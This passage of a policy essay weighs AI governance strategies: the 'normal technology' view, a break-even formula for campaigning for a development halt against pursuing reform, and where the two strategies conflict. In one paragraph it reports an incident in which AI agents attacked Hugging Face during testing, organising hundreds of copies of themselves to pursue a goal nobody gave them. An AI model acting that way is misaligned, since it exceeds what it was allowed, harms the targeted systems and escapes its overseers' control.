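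They are most critical of what they call extraordinary interventions. A policy is more extraordinary if it acts before harm has occurred, if it restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. The Sanders-Casar bill fits the first two descriptions but not the third, since it would have to pass Congress. Amodei's proposed law is similar. By their standard, both would need a stronger justification than ordinary safety rules, though both could in principle have one.

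In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study how society adapts to advanced AI (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). Its subjects include the prospects for recursive self-improvement, which the 2025 essay had mostly treated as a gradual increase in automation. They still expect human institutions to limit the speed of change, but now write that those institutions need serious reform. Their plan includes alignment among several defences, of which they consider resilience the most neglected.

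Their best evidence is economic. In May, US economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. The writer Derek Thompson accepted this part of their case but rejected their view of AI's dangers. He was right to separate the two questions, because a model could escape from a laboratory even if most offices were still learning to use chatbots.

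The strongest evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's position comes from inside AI companies. In May, in the newsletter named after their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they and their colleagues accepted "mounting evidence" that agents can do certain kinds of work almost unaided for very long periods. The essay had located AI's risks mainly in deployment, where an organisation would already have tested a system on less important work. But in the attack on Hugging Face in July, the agents did their harm during testing, before anyone had adopted the product.

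*Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes one group who see the incident as the beginnings of a machine civilisation and another who see it as an ordinary security failure, with exposed passwords and software that had too many privileges. The second reading fits the normal-technology view, and OpenAI's analysis suggests that familiar precautions would probably have prevented the attack. But ordinary software doesn't organise hundreds of copies of itself to pursue a goal nobody gave it. The incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy for current systems more than their view of the danger.

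*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if so, that doesn't show the essay is wrong. Resilience also has supporters who take superintelligence more seriously. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) includes artificial superintelligence among the systems that may arrive and still wants resilience to be a core part of national AI strategy.

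### A break-even calculation

Narayanan and Kapoor object to choosing policies by multiplying probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. This is a good reason to distrust any single answer, but a calculation can still show which disagreements matter most.

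Suppose a movement has to choose between reform and a campaign for a halt. Reform leaves a risk of catastrophe *r*. The campaign succeeds with probability *h*, and a successful halt leaves a risk *d*, because someone might break it or development might resume too early. If the campaign fails, the risk is *f*. The campaign is the better choice when:

h × d + (1 − h) × f < r

If *f* is greater than *r*, and *r* greater than *d*, this means the chance of success must be above:

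(f − r) ÷ (f − d)

The numbers below are invented.

| Risk with reform (*r*) | Risk after a successful halt (*d*) | Risk after a failed campaign (*f*) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 22% | 12% |
| 20% | 5% | 30% | 40% |
| 10% | 5% | 12% | 29% |
| 5% | 4% | 7% | 67% |

In the first and last rows, a failed campaign adds 2 percentage points of risk. Success removes 15 points in the first row but only 1 in the last, so a campaign with a low chance of success is worth trying only in the first. People who disagree about a halt may therefore agree about its chance of political success and differ only about how dangerous careful development is. In the second row, failure adds 10 points instead of 2, so the campaign needs more than three times the chance of success it needs in the first.

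Nobody can fill in these numbers with much confidence. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton called Evan Hubinger's estimate of an extinction risk above 10 percent "not unreasonable", and criticizes journalists for rarely asking where such figures come from. Hubinger's estimate also isn't an estimate of *r* as defined here, since neither man was asked to assume that companies and governments carry out a particular set of reforms.

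The formula also leaves a good deal out:

- **Other costs and benefits.** It counts only catastrophe. Delayed medicines, lost freedom and concentrated power don't appear.
- **Partial success.** A campaign for a permanent ban might win a two-year pause, or a law with weak enforcement.
- **Changing odds.** A serious accident could raise *h* overnight, while cheaper training would raise *d* by making a halt easier to break.
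- **Combining strategies.** People can work on both at once, and each kind of work changes the results of the other.

The last omission is the most serious. If a failed campaign still frightened companies into accepting strong safety tests, *f* could fall below *r*. The campaign would then be worth running even if the chance of a halt were tiny. Technical work can also lower *d*, because safety researchers would use the time a halt provided and be better prepared when it ended.

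Whether to combine the two strategies depends on how they interact. If the campaign in the first row has a 12 percent chance of success, each strategy alone leaves a risk of about 20 percent. If the movement divides its effort, the chance of a halt might fall to 8 percent, while continued technical work reduces the risk to 4 percent after a halt and 21 percent without one. The total risk would then be 0.08 × 4 + 0.92 × 21, or about 19.6 percent, slightly lower than under either strategy alone. If the two groups instead undermined each other and the risk without a halt rose to 23 percent, the total would be about 21.5 percent, higher than under either.

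The break-even point is also a poor guide for a single donor or researcher, who can't switch the whole movement from one strategy to the other. In the first row, raising the chance of a halt by 1 percentage point lowers the risk by 0.17 points (1 percent of the 17-point gap between failure and success). The reduction is the same whether the chance rises from 2 to 3 percent or from 12 to 13. The donor should compare that reduction with what the same money could achieve in reform.

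### Where the strategies conflict

A national race for superiority is hard to combine with other strategies because it gives rivals a reason to race and makes them less likely to trust a later offer to stop. According to the comparison of governance strategies, it is the hardest choice to reverse. Cooperative Development makes it easier to change strategy later, because governments can tighten its rules step by step until they amount to a moratorium.

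Open releases of powerful models also bring the two strategies into conflict. They could help defenders and prevent a few companies from dominating, as Narayanan and Kapoor hope, but a government that later wanted a halt could not recall the copies. A careful company that stays at the frontier creates a similar problem if its presence speeds up everyone else, because that leaves less time to arrange a halt.

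The two strategies probably compete less for people and money than it seems. A researcher who understands how language models work internally may be a poor organiser, and vice versa, so moving either to the other strategy would gain little. The strategies compete more for skilled policy staff and for the attention of legislators, who may pass one weak AI law and then see no need for a stronger one.

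Many other measures serve both strategies. Regulators can use records of chip ownership to enforce a pacing rule or a halt. Protection against theft keeps a dangerous model away from criminals now and would keep it from secret projects during a pause. Incident reports and whistleblower protections are also on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, so even people who think superintelligence is a confused idea could support them. Carlsmith's case for pursuing restraint and technical safety together is easiest to accept for measures like these, because nobody has to decide first which assumptions are correct.
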